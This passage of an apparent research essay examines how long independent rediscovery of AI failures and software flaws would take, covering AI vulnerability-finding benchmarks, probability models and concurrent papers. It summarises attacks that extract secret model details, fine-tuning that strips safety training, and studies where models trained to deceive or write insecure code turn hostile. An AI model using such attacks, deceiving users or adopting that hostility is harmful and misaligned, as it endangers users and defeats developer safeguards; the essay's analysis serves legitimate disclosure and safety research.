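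Two other groups supplied the file and got very different results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), from University College London, tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with tools for searching and reading the code but no hints about the flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. The models found the FreeBSD flaw in 4 of 9 attempts and the OpenBSD flaw in none of 9. Their usual mistake was to settle early on other suspicious-looking code in the file.

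Kimi K2 found nothing in 18 attempts, although it had passed Fort's FreeBSD test and come second on OpenBSD. It proposed more candidate flaws than either of the other models. David and Gervais may understate what the best models could do by then. They call one model Claude Opus 4.7 but give the identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so they may have tested the older model.

By contrast, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in every run, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan in every run, but got only partial results on flaws in the video software FFmpeg and another cryptography library, wolfSSL.

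Vidoc's researchers chose the file but not the passage within it. The model first divided the file into chunks, 42 of them in the FreeBSD case, and a separate copy of the model then examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the project. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs on the undivided file. Dividing the file seems to have narrowed the search much as a person had in the earlier tests by picking out the function, although the prompts and scoring also differed. Vidoc does not report how many false alarms the other 41 chunks produced, so its success rates show that the method can find the flaw but not how much checking a user would have to do.

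### Given many files

Fort's next test, in *System Over Model*, used a scanner that treats every file in a project alike. One model call writes a short briefing on the file, a second looks for common types of flaw, and several rounds of review try to remove false alarms. Fort first ran the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models, run three times each, detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models were also in his earlier test of the repaired function. Their false alarms fell from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, but they now missed the real flaw in 3 of 9 runs.

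Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling the model where to look. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated with the highest confidence, and several were real bugs that nobody had reported, including one about 26 years old whose severity was still uncertain. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other tests together cost under $100.

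Fort does not report that either whole-kernel scan found the famous flaw in the system it scanned. For FreeBSD, he argued that the scanner handles each file separately, so it would give the same result for the flawed file in a scan of any size. That is a reasonable argument about whether the scanner would flag the file, but it does not show that anyone would have picked that warning out of hundreds.

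clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, by a researcher who teaches a course on such methods, describes an outside trial on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. The author ran Fort's scanner with two small models, and both first runs failed to report it. One model had imagined a safety check that was not in the code, while the other had noticed the flaw and then dropped it during review.

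When the author repeated the relevant steps, the first model detected the flaw in all 17 runs, and the second model's finding survived review in 11 of 14 tries. The first failure was therefore mostly bad luck. But the author knew which file to try again. Someone without that knowledge would have had to repeat the whole scan and check all its warnings. Of the 30 findings that the first model's scan had marked as valid, only one was real, and it was a different bug. An extra review step, which checked whether an attacker could reach the code, cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the known flaw every time the author submitted it.

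The table lists the tests from the least information given to the most. "Partly right" means that a run's main finding was the flaw and that its explanation was right in part (for OpenBSD, on at least two of the three parts).

| What the models received | Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole project, with files ranked by the model | Carlini and colleagues | Found after hundreds of files | Found in about 1,000 runs |
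| A whole kernel, every file treated alike | Fort, later scanner | No find reported; other bugs found | No find reported; other candidates found |
| About 50 files | clearbluejar | Missed in the first run of both models | Not tested |
| The file | Semgrep | 2 of 40 partly right | 1 of 40 partly right |
| The file, with tools for reading code | David and Gervais | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The file, with a briefing and several rounds of review | Fort, later scanner | 13 of 18 | Not tested |
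| The file, divided into chunks by the model | Vidoc Security | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The function | Semgrep | About 25 of 40 partly right | About 29 of 40 partly right |
| The function, with context or a hint | Fort | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 complete, 1 nearly so |

Different groups used different models and standards of success, so small differences between rows mean little. The OpenBSD figure in the last row looks worse than the one above it mainly because Fort's top grade required the full chain of reasoning. Semgrep's runs rarely produced that full chain either.

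### The system or the selection

Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model". Anthropic had also ranked files, run many copies and filtered the results, so it would be unfair to compare its whole system with a bare model. If a good system can direct a cheap model to the right code, or the model is cheap enough to run on all the code, the skill needed for the last step is already widespread.

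A fair amount of evidence supports this. Dividing up a file and reviewing the findings more carefully both seem to have changed the results a great deal, and the whole-kernel scan found real bugs without anyone knowing where they were. In later searches, AISLE reported three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its work there, and was credited with six in the file-transfer program curl, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reportedly found none. Semgrep, which sells a custom harness (the software built around a model), later described a "big gap between raw models and custom harnesses" in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*.

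Critics reply that Fort's first test began after the hard part was over. Semgrep made the strongest claim, that "discovery is orders of magnitude harder than verification". Its experiment supports the claim that discovery is harder, since the same models did far better once someone had picked out the function. But the experiment never tested models on a whole project, so it does not show how much harder discovery is.

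Fort and the critics agree that narrowing the search matters, but they disagree about whether cheap systems can already do it well enough. The single-function tests can't settle this, because someone who knew where the bug was had already narrowed the search. The whole-kernel scan is much better evidence for Fort, because its models had no such help.

Finding other bugs in the same kernel shows that a cheap search can discover bugs, but not how soon it would have rediscovered the flaw that Anthropic published. AISLE's later FreeBSD finds have the same limitation. They could not have included that flaw, which had already been fixed, and they may overlap with other flaws that Anthropic had found but not yet disclosed.

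AISLE had been using AI to look for bugs since mid-2025 and had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities. Yet Fort does not claim that it found either of the famous flaws before Anthropic did. AISLE may never have looked at that code. If so, its models' ability to recognise the FreeBSD flaw in April 2026 would not have affected the discovery rate until somebody ran them on that code.

Some commentators did not make this distinction. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, cites AISLE's ability to "replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes" with cheaper models as a reason to doubt how large an advance Mythos Preview was. (According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE.) But Fort's first post covered two of the flaws, and gave the models the function containing each one. The doubt may still be justified, but supporting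 it requires evidence from unguided searches.

### From two software flaws to failures of AI systems

Most of the comparison rests on two flaws, which gave different results. Several models could find the FreeBSD flaw once they had the file, but only Opus 4.6 with Vidoc's method reliably found the OpenBSD flaw from the same starting point. An average of the two would be a poor guide to how models would do on a third. Both flaws are also probably unrepresentative of what Anthropic's model found, because Anthropic picked them as showcases from a much larger collection, most of which it could not yet discuss.

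Nearly everyone who ran a test had something to gain from the result. Anthropic had to justify restricting its model, while AISLE and Vidoc sell systems that would be worth less if the model were all that mattered. Semgrep's advice to combine models with conventional scanning fits its own products. The University College London test had no such obvious interest, but it was small, and it is unclear which Claude model it used. The published prompts and run-by-run results help because readers can check what each model received.

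None of the tests measured time to rediscovery. Calculating a discovery rate requires multiplying the success rate per run by the number of runs people would have made on that code.

Software also suits this kind of search unusually well. A program has a fixed set of files that a scanner can go through one by one, and a crash confirms many flaws. A failure of an AI system usually has no file or function to point to. The nearest equivalent to giving the location would be to name the type of input or the training conditions that produce the failure, and the possible inputs are endless. Testers may also disagree about whether an odd answer is a failure. These differences would make unguided discovery harder relative to replication. For some AI failures, though, multiple triggers and gradual hints shorten the search, which may make up for these differences.

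## Why publication hides the rediscovery time

To learn how long others would take to find a failure, the first finder would have to keep quiet until someone else found it. Publication ends that wait, because the people most likely to find the failure unaided are also among the most likely to read about it. After that, they can replicate it but can no longer rediscover it. Observers then see many replications but have almost no evidence of what would have happened without publication.

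### The discovery rate in formulas

Suppose that other parties find a failure at a constant discovery rate r. The chance that at least one of them has found it by time t is

1 − exp(−rt),

where exp(−rt), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt, is the chance that nobody has. The average wait is 1/r. With an r of 0.05 per month, the results are nearly the same as in the earlier month-by-month calculation. The formula allows for a find at any moment, though, so at higher rates the two differ a little. A 30% chance in each month corresponds to an r of about 0.36 per month.

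Individual waits vary a lot around the average. With an average of 20 months, half of all waits end within 14 months. There is a 5% chance that someone finds the failure in the first month, and a 5% chance that nobody has found it after five years.

When people search separately, their rates of discovery add up. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the failure in a given month, the combined monthly rate r is 0.1 and the average wait is ten months. If each of them has a 1 in a million chance, r is 0.001 and the average wait is 83 years. So even if we knew that 1,000 people had the skill to find a failure, we could not tell whether rediscovery would take months or decades.

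### What observers can see after publication

Suppose m readers try to reproduce a published failure and each succeeds at a rate of s per day. The average time to the first replication is then 1/(ms), or one day if 100 readers each succeed at a rate of 1% a day. This formula does not include the discovery rate r, which depends on how many people would have searched for the failure without the publication and how quickly each would have found it. Nearly all of those people have now learned of the failure from the publication.

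News takes time to spread, so a few independent finds can still happen after publication. In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, Lipton (2011) presented a model by his co-author Ken Regan to explain why different people sometimes prove a long-open theorem at almost the same time. In the model, proofs arrive at a constant rate r, and a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. If news takes time u to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is 1 − exp(−ru). In one example, the other researchers would produce half a proof per decade on average and the news takes three months to spread, so the chance is about 1.2%.

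The same formula gives the chance of seeing an independent rediscovery of an AI failure after its publication:

| Time the news takes to reach the people who might find the failure | If the chance of rediscovery is 5% a month | If it is 30% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 8% |
| 3 months | 14% | 66% |
| 12 months | 46% | 99% |

When the news spreads within a week, an observer will probably see no independent rediscovery at either rate, so seeing none is almost no evidence that the failure was hard to find. The table also shows that faster news makes independent rediscoveries rarer even if people are as good at finding failures as before.

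In Regan's model, a theorem never gets easier to prove. Lipton took five famous pairs of proofs, which had taken roughly 27 years to arrive on average, and estimated that about 4% of prominent theorems should have a second independent proof within a year. His impression, not based on a count, was that the true share was higher. In the comments, the mathematician Tim Gowers gave a likely reason, which is that a problem often goes from hopeless to reasonable because other results have supplied better tools. Another reader gave the example of a method for telling knots apart, which four groups submitted to the same journal within a few days in 1984, after all starting from recent work by the mathematician Jones.

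A discovery rate can also stay low because nobody needs the result. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes a theorem about symmetry that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870, but readers had overlooked it, perhaps because the theorem had little use until mathematicians had nearly completed a much larger classification. The discovery rate was near zero for a century, then rose enough for two people to find the theorem in the same year.

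If the rate r changes over time, the formula still works with rt replaced by the rate added up over the whole period. But then we can't reliably estimate the current rate from past years. Anthropic's many-shot jailbreak needed models that accept very long inputs, so the years in which nobody found it on older models are very weak evidence of how soon someone else would have found it in 2024.

### When someone does wait

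The first person to find a failure can collect data on the rediscovery rate r by withholding it, provided they would hear if someone else found it. The estimate of r is the number of independent finds divided by the total waiting time, including waits that ended without a find.

People who count only the failures that were rediscovered before publication will think that rediscovery is much faster than it is. Suppose that researchers withhold 100 failures for six months each before publishing them, and that independent rediscovery takes 20 months on average. Others will rediscover about 26 of the failures before publication, on average 2.9 months after the first find, so someone who looked only at those 26 would underestimate the average by about 17 months. The correct estimate also includes the time spent waiting for the other 74. The waits add up to about 520 months, 75 for the rediscovered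 failures and 444 for the rest, and dividing 520 by the 26 rediscoveries gives 20 months.

If nobody rediscovers a failure before publication, the data give only a lower limit on the average rediscovery time. If the rate of rediscovery is constant, c days without one show with 95% confidence that the average is at least about c/3 days, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. Kaminsky's DNS flaw of 2008 had no recorded outside rediscovery for 111 days after the first contact with CERT, so the limit is about 37 days, provided that another finder would have come forward. If Kaminsky had published after a week, the limit would have been just over two days.

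Sometimes news of a published finding doesn't travel, so later discoveries of the same thing are still independent. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several such cases. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike in each year of the war. If each side had been quickly rediscovering what the other had published, the titles should have stayed similar. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians did a good deal of work on problems of the kind that had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, even though he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer.

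These cases show that capable people can go years or decades without making a discovery. They are less useful for estimating a typical r, because titles are a crude measure of what a paper found, and people tell the story about Diaconis because the wait was so long.

Patents provide a more direct measure of how publication affects repeated finds. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but later began to publish them after 18 months. According to a study that Clancy describes, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15% as a result. Publication therefore prevented some duplicate work, but most of the overlap remained, which suggests that many inventors do not read what the office publishes. Some people who missed the publication of an AI failure presumably also find it independently long afterwards. Their finds would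 be useful data on r if they could show that they had not already seen any evidence of the failure.

### Reading a single gap

Sometimes observers know the dates of exactly two independent finds of the same failure. The single gap between those dates is very weak evidence of how long rediscovery takes on average.

Call the gap T and the unknown average wait M, and assume a constant rate. The chance that T is shorter than 0.0253M is 2.5%, because 1 − exp(−0.0253) = 0.025. The chance that T is longer than 3.69M is also 2.5%, because exp(−3.69) = 0.025. In the remaining 95% of cases, T lies between 0.0253M and 3.69M. Turning this round gives a 95% interval for the average wait:

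T/3.69 < M < T/0.0253.

The interval's upper end is about 146 times its lower end. For a gap of four months, such as the one between the private report of prompt injection and its public demonstration in 2022, the interval runs from about five weeks to 13 years.

The interval is wide because the waits vary so much. If the second finder arrives after four months, either rediscovery usually takes about that long or the second finder was lucky. The interval also extends much further upwards than downwards, because a find can come at any time. A short gap is therefore not very surprising even when the average wait is long, but a gap many times the average is very rare.

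More gaps would narrow the interval considerably. Ten gaps averaging four months would give an interval of 2.3 to 8.3 months. But all ten failures would need the same discovery rate, and nobody could be sure of that.

The gaps between successive discoveries of the same result can differ widely. Kepler published a classification of certain regular tilings of the plane in 1619. Whitty lists three rediscoveries, by Paul Robin in 1887, Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and Alfredo Andreini in 1907, so the gaps were 268, 18 and 2 years. Someone who knew only the last gap would calculate an interval from about six months to 79 years, which excludes the three gaps' average of 96 years. The rate of rediscovery had presumably risen since Kepler's time, and the formula does not allow for that.

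### Whether replicators would have been finders

Even if the lag does not measure r, a defender of the argument from fast replication has a good reply. Quick replications show that many people have the skill, equipment and interest to work on failures of this kind. Some of them were probably testing the same systems before publication, and one of them might soon have found the failure.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can test how much this reply can support. It multiplies the prior odds by the probability of the evidence if rediscovery were fast, divided by its probability if rediscovery were slow. The table below compares fast replication with an independent manuscript, written without knowledge of the publication, that appears in the same month. All the probabilities are invented, and the prior odds are even. The replication figures are those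 used earlier for easy and hard failures.

| What happens after publication | Probability if rediscovery would be fast | Probability if it would be slow | Resulting chance that it would be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replicates within a week | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Nobody replicates within a week | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| An independent manuscript appears in the same month | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% |
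| No such manuscript appears | 0.70 | 0.98 | 42% |

Fast replication multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while an independent manuscript multiplies them by 0.30/0.02, or 15. The reply is correct that replication is evidence, but it is weak evidence. In this example, if readers replicate the failure within a week and no independent manuscript appears, the chance that the failure was about to be rediscovered is about 46%, assuming that the two updates are otherwise unrelated. That is slightly lower than the chance for a failure about which we know nothing.

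The most important figure is the 0.80, the chance that readers quickly replicate a failure that would have been slow to find. If it were 0.30, fast replication would raise an even chance to 76%, and the reply would be fairly strong. That might be realistic for failures that are hard to reproduce from a written description, as the TEA laser was. For a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste, the figure is probably close to 1, so fast replication is hardly evidence. Yet people are most likely to make the argument about failures of this kind, because they are replicated fastest.

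The reply also depends on the replicators having been interested before they read the publication, which one could check by asking them. If 50 people reproduced a failure and three of them had been testing similar inputs in the month before publication, those three are evidence about the discovery rate. The other 47 may be just as skilled, but they may have looked only because of the publication.

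### Merton and the discoveries made once

The idea that someone else would have made a discovery anyway has a long history in sociology. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. The best-known examples of these "multiples" are calculus, by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, by Darwin and Wallace.

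The sociologist Robert Merton extended the claim to discoveries with only one known finder, which he called singletons. In a 1961 paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises singletons on this thesis as "merely forestalled multiples". On this view, other people were on their way to the same discovery, but the first announcement stopped them, so we have no record of their finding it.

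Under Merton's thesis, every singleton is therefore a case of censoring. If the thesis is true, someone would eventually have rediscovered every published failure of an AI system. But the thesis, like the claim Zou and colleagues made about their jailbreaks, gives no date for the rediscovery, so it does not show that publication changed little.

Merton (1963) based part of his case on how scientists behave. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he described how they keep early work secret, publish too soon to establish a claim, and fight over who was first. In one survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry was the most common motive for work after personal curiosity. Scientists who hurry like this evidently believe that others are close behind them. They may well be right, since they know their own fields, but they cannot see how far the others have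 got, and the fear of being beaten may lead them to overestimate the competition.

Discoveries that their finders never announced are better evidence. Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century chemist and physicist, left many findings unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries. Because he hadn't published them, the later finds are true rediscoveries. But a modern reader of his papers can easily recognise findings that others have since rediscovered, and may overlook those that nobody has.

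Merton knew that the thesis was hard to test and called it "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in Whitty). No list of discoveries could contradict it, because a discovery made by two people separately seems to confirm it, and when only one person makes a discovery, defenders of the thesis can say that the announcement stopped the others.

Merton also acknowledged in the 1963 paper that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others were working on the same problem without solving it. He concluded that nobody really knew how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem for it to be solved within a given time. Without knowing how many tried, one cannot calculate a discovery rate. Two discoveries in a year would suggest that the problem was easy if three groups were working on it, but if 3,000 were, they would suggest that a given group had little chance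 of solving it.

Merton concluded from this that if funders try to avoid duplicate work by supporting only one or a few groups on each problem, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. So even Merton thought a discovery was inevitable only under certain conditions, including that enough people were looking. The paper also concedes that although others would eventually rediscover what a genius found, it would take a considerable number of them. Similarly, if an unusually good tester found a failure, everyone else's discovery rate for it may be low.

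Merton also rejected the inference that all but one of a multiple's finders are superfluous. A discovery can appear in print and go unnoticed until somebody makes it again, so a second finder makes it more likely that others hear of it. Likewise, a developer who ignores one report of an AI failure may act on a second, in which case the second finder made a difference even though the failure was already known.

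Clancy raises a simpler objection to lists such as Ogburn and Thomas's. The compilers collected multiples and did not count discoveries that had one finder, so the lists show only that several people can have the same idea. Studies that count both suggest that in any one project, academic researchers face roughly a 2 to 3% chance that someone else will publish the same finding first. If a project takes a year and the rate stays constant, the chance that nobody else would make the discovery within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Clancy considers even this an optimistic estimate of rediscovery, since many projects take longer than a year. On these figures rediscovery is far from inevitable, although the assumption of a constant rate is as doubtful here as it was for theorems.

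### How many finders a discovery has

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton instead explained multiples by chance. In their model, each possible discovery has an expected number of independent finders, λ, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often unconnected events coincide by chance. The chance that nobody makes the discovery is exp(−λ), and the chance that exactly one person does is λ exp(−λ).

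| Expected number of finders (λ) | Nobody makes the discovery | One finder | More than one finder | Share of discoveries made at all that have more than one finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

When the model has an average of one finder per possible discovery, 37% of possible discoveries have no finder. Of the discoveries that people do make, 42% are multiples and 58% are singletons. Each singleton had only one potential finder, so no announcement forestalled a second. A long list of multiples therefore doesn't show that discovery is nearly inevitable or that Merton's thesis is true.

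The expected number of finders, λ, is the discovery rate multiplied by the time people spend searching without hearing of one another's finds. At a rate of 5% a month, λ is 1 after 20 months of such searching and 0.1 after two months. The same failure could therefore belong in the first or second row, depending on how long finders waited to share it.

The sociologists Brannigan and Wanner challenged the model in 1983 because it treats the finders as unconnected. They argued that the historical data fit better if each discovery makes another less likely, as would happen when researchers hear of a find and stop looking. This effect hides the rediscovery time of a published failure. If Brannigan and Wanner were right, historical counts of multiples understate how often people would have made the same discovery in isolation, which gives some support to Merton.

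We cannot tell from the counts how much they understate it, because possible discoveries that nobody has made leave no record. Suppose we added to the second row of the table a million possible discoveries, each with almost no chance of being made. The proportions of singletons and multiples among known discoveries would stay the same, but the share of possible discoveries that anyone makes would fall to almost nothing.

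Evidence also suggests that discoveries differ greatly in how many finders they attract. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's 264 and Simonton's 1,434. In all four, discoveries with many finders were more common than the Poisson distribution predicts. This would happen if some discoveries had a much higher λ than others. Li and colleagues rejected the Poisson model but thought their results supported Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable. That conclusion goes too far, because a collection of multiples does not show how many discoveries had only one finder or none.

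Their own collection also relies on an indirect measure. It counts papers as versions of the same breakthrough if each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, which can happen even if they found different things. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) criticises the index behind this method because a single missing citation can move the index from one end of its scale to the other, and the index can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites another. The long tail in the two older collections does not depend on this index.

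Because λ varies between failures, it is risky to apply an average to a particular one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all AI failures have an expected 0.1 finders and the other half an expected 2. About 62% of the failures that anyone found would then have more than one finder, which would suggest that others usually find the same failures. But for any failure in the first half, there is a 90% chance that nobody would ever find it.

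Clancy suggests that importance explains much of the variation, since ideas that look promising in advance attract more people. If the chance that someone else makes an important discovery is 10% a year instead of 2 to 3%, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%. Discoveries whose importance became clear only afterwards are most at risk of a long wait, because few people had a reason to look for them. Some AI failures are probably of this kind, and publication would then create both the interest in the failure and the many people who replicate it.

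## What concurrent work shows

When a group publishes a failure, another group sometimes already has a paper on the same failure nearly ready. The second group chose its subject, ran its tests and recognised the result without a published description to work from. Its paper is therefore much better evidence about the discovery rate than a quick replication, as in the earlier Bayes example.

If the other group had found the failure before publication day, nobody needs to estimate how long it would have taken someone else to find it. It may still be unclear when that group would have made the failure public, or when a misuser would have learned of it.

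A project that had started but not yet found anything is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery. Suppose a group has tested one kind of input for two months without finding a failure, then reads a paper that describes one. It will probably have results within the week, and it may honestly call its work concurrent. But without the paper, it might have needed another month or given up. The most important date is when the group first had the result, which papers seldom report.

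### Two papers in March 2024

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 11 March 2024) showed that outsiders could work out details of commercial language models that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret, by analysing the models' answers to queries. These details included a model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size, and some of its internal numbers. Three days later, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta) described a very similar approach that relied on the same mathematical fact about how such models produce their outputs.

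Carlini's group published its timeline in a blog post with the same title as its paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Finlayson's group did not say when it began, but its paper gives the dates when the group collected its data.

| Date | Carlini's group | Finlayson's group |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Discovers the method but sees no interesting use for it | |
| October 2023 | Realises that the method would work on commercial services | Finlayson and others post a paper on a related use of the same mathematical fact |
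| November 2023 | Builds a working demonstration | |
| December 2023 | Warns the companies | |
| 1–19 February 2024 | | Collects data from an OpenAI model |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its service, shortly after Google | |
| 11 March 2024 | Posts its paper | |
| 14 March 2024 | | Posts its paper |

Finlayson's group finished collecting data 21 days before Carlini's paper appeared and 13 days before OpenAI changed its service, so neither event can have given the group the idea. Finlayson's group also had to devise a way to handle OpenAI's service giving different answers to the same query, a problem Carlini's group did not appear to have had. People who copy a method usually copy its solutions too, so this difference is some evidence that the groups worked separately.

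On balance, Finlayson's group seems to have found the attack independently. In December, Carlini's group had warned every company it knew to be vulnerable, as well as several others, so people at a number of companies knew about the attack by February. A rumour could have reached Finlayson's group, but nothing suggests that one did, and the group had been working with the underlying mathematics since before the warnings.

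The gap between the two discoveries depends on what counts as finding the failure. Carlini's group realised in October 2023 that commercial services were vulnerable, and Finlayson's group must have known by February 2024, at most about four and a half months later. But Carlini's group had had the method since 2020 without seeing that it mattered, and counting from then, the gap is more than three years. Both figures are correct, so someone could use this case to argue for either fast or slow rediscovery.

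The three days between the papers are a poor measure of either gap. The first version of Finlayson's paper discusses Carlini's paper and OpenAI's response to it, so Finlayson's group had read it before posting. Researchers often hurry to post their own work when they see that a rival has published. Without Carlini's paper, Finlayson's might have appeared some weeks later.

Finlayson and colleagues called the coincidence "a remarkable case of simultaneous discovery" and gave it a section of their paper. Carlini and colleagues used it in a later version of theirs to defend publication. They wrote that the concurrent work showed the attack was simple to identify, so malicious actors were likely to discover it whether or not anyone reported it. This is a better argument than the ones other attack papers have made from simplicity alone, because it points to people who did find the failure. But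 those people were researchers who had already published on the mathematics involved. Their discovery shows that another expert group could find the failure, and is much weaker evidence about criminals, who may have neither the background nor much use for a model's width.

The case also shows that a first finder can change a good deal even when a rival is close behind. Carlini's group warned the companies, and both Google and OpenAI had made the attack harder or more expensive before either paper appeared. Finlayson's group described the leak as arguably a useful feature, because it lets customers check which model they get, and its paper mentions no advance warning to the companies. If Carlini's group had never looked at commercial services, the public would probably have learned of the weakness at about the same time, but before the companies had defended against it.

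On the other hand, Carlini's group could not keep the width of a rival's model secret by withholding it. At OpenAI's request, the group did not publish the width it had measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Three days later, Finlayson's group published an estimate for a version of the same model, most likely 4,096.

### Other papers that nearly coincided

On 4 and 5 October 2023, two groups posted papers reporting that a small amount of further training can largely remove a language model's safety training. The first, *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested eight freely downloadable models from five organisations. The second, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), tested one of the same models, from Meta's Llama 2 family, and also GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had just begun letting customers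 train further.

Qi and colleagues' study appeared a day after Yang and colleagues' paper, and nobody could have done it in a day. Qi and colleagues had also told OpenAI about their results before publication, so anyone who wanted a firmer date could look for that message. Yang and colleagues wrote that malicious actors would inevitably try such attacks in secret and perhaps already had. The second paper is evidence that other researchers were already trying them, but not that anyone had misused the technique.

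The two groups' findings only partly overlapped. Yang and colleagues trained their models on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also reported that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety, though to a lesser extent, which could affect a company that only wants to adapt a model to its own work. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) summarised both papers in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* and credited the result about harmless data to Qi and colleagues alone. So Qi and colleagues reported one failure that a rival group also found and another that no rival appears to have found, even though both groups were training the same kind of model in the same months.

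A month earlier, several groups had found that a model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot give it in the other. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described this as a surprising failure to generalise. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son was. In a controlled test on invented people, a version of GPT-3 trained on descriptions followed by names gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description. When given the name, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time.

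Berglund and colleagues posted their paper on 21 September 2023. They say that Allen-Zhu and Li, who published a few days later, had found the same failure concurrently. They also describe an August paper by Grosse and others as contemporary with their own. The three groups used quite different methods. Berglund's group gave existing models further training, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch, and Grosse's group traced which training texts had influenced a model's answers. Training models from scratch takes more than a few days, so Allen-Zhu and Li must have begun before Berglund's paper appeared. It is less certain that Berglund's group worked independently of the August paper, since they had six weeks to read it, but two of them had come upon the failure while working on an earlier project.

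Researchers could have found this failure any time after GPT-3 came out in 2020, but about three years passed before three groups reported it within seven weeks. If reports had arrived at a constant average rate of one every three years, the chance of two more within seven weeks of the first would be about 1 in 1,000. People tend to notice such clusters and overlook cases without them, but the discovery rate had probably also risen by 2023, when far more researchers were studying these models.

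Two papers from February 2025 reported related findings, but whether they count as the same discovery depends on how similar two findings must be. On 12 February, Vaugrante and colleagues posted *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), which found that models trained to deceive users on chosen topics also produced more hate speech and other toxic text. On 24 February, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained only to write insecure computer code also began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

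Both groups saw narrow training cause wider bad behaviour, and twelve days is too short for Betley's group to have done its experiments in response. If the failure is defined as that general effect, the two papers are concurrent work on it. If it is defined as the surprising breadth of the change, Vaugrante's paper may not count. Vaugrante's group reported the toxicity as a side effect of an attack, and a reader of its paper would not necessarily have expected insecure code to have such broad consequences. Anyone counting rivals should decide how close a match has to be before looking for them, since it is easy to see a resemblance afterwards.

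### Testing for independence

Dated records, such as drafts, experiment logs, messages to a developer and data collection dates, are the best evidence that a group did not learn of the failure from someone else. Work that must have taken longer than the time between the papers is nearly as good. A similar posting date is weak evidence when the work is quick, because a group could read about a jailbreak on Monday, try it on six models by Wednesday and post a paper on Friday.

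Two groups may also have found the same failure at the same time because something new prompted both to look. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and OpenAI opened its training service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in late August. Qi and colleagues name both as reasons for their study. A shared trigger like this does not make the discoveries less independent, because Meta and OpenAI would have released their products whether or not Yang's group published. But it limits what the discoveries show about how quickly rediscovery would happen in later months.

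Suppose the discovery rate for a failure is 0.5 a month for the first three months after a new product appears, while many people are trying it out, and 0.02 a month afterwards. There is a 78% chance that someone finds the failure in those three months. If nobody does, the average wait from then on is 50 months. Two papers that appear soon after a release are therefore evidence of a high discovery rate at that time. They may be only weak evidence about the rate for a failure that someone publishes two years later, when most people have moved on to newer models.

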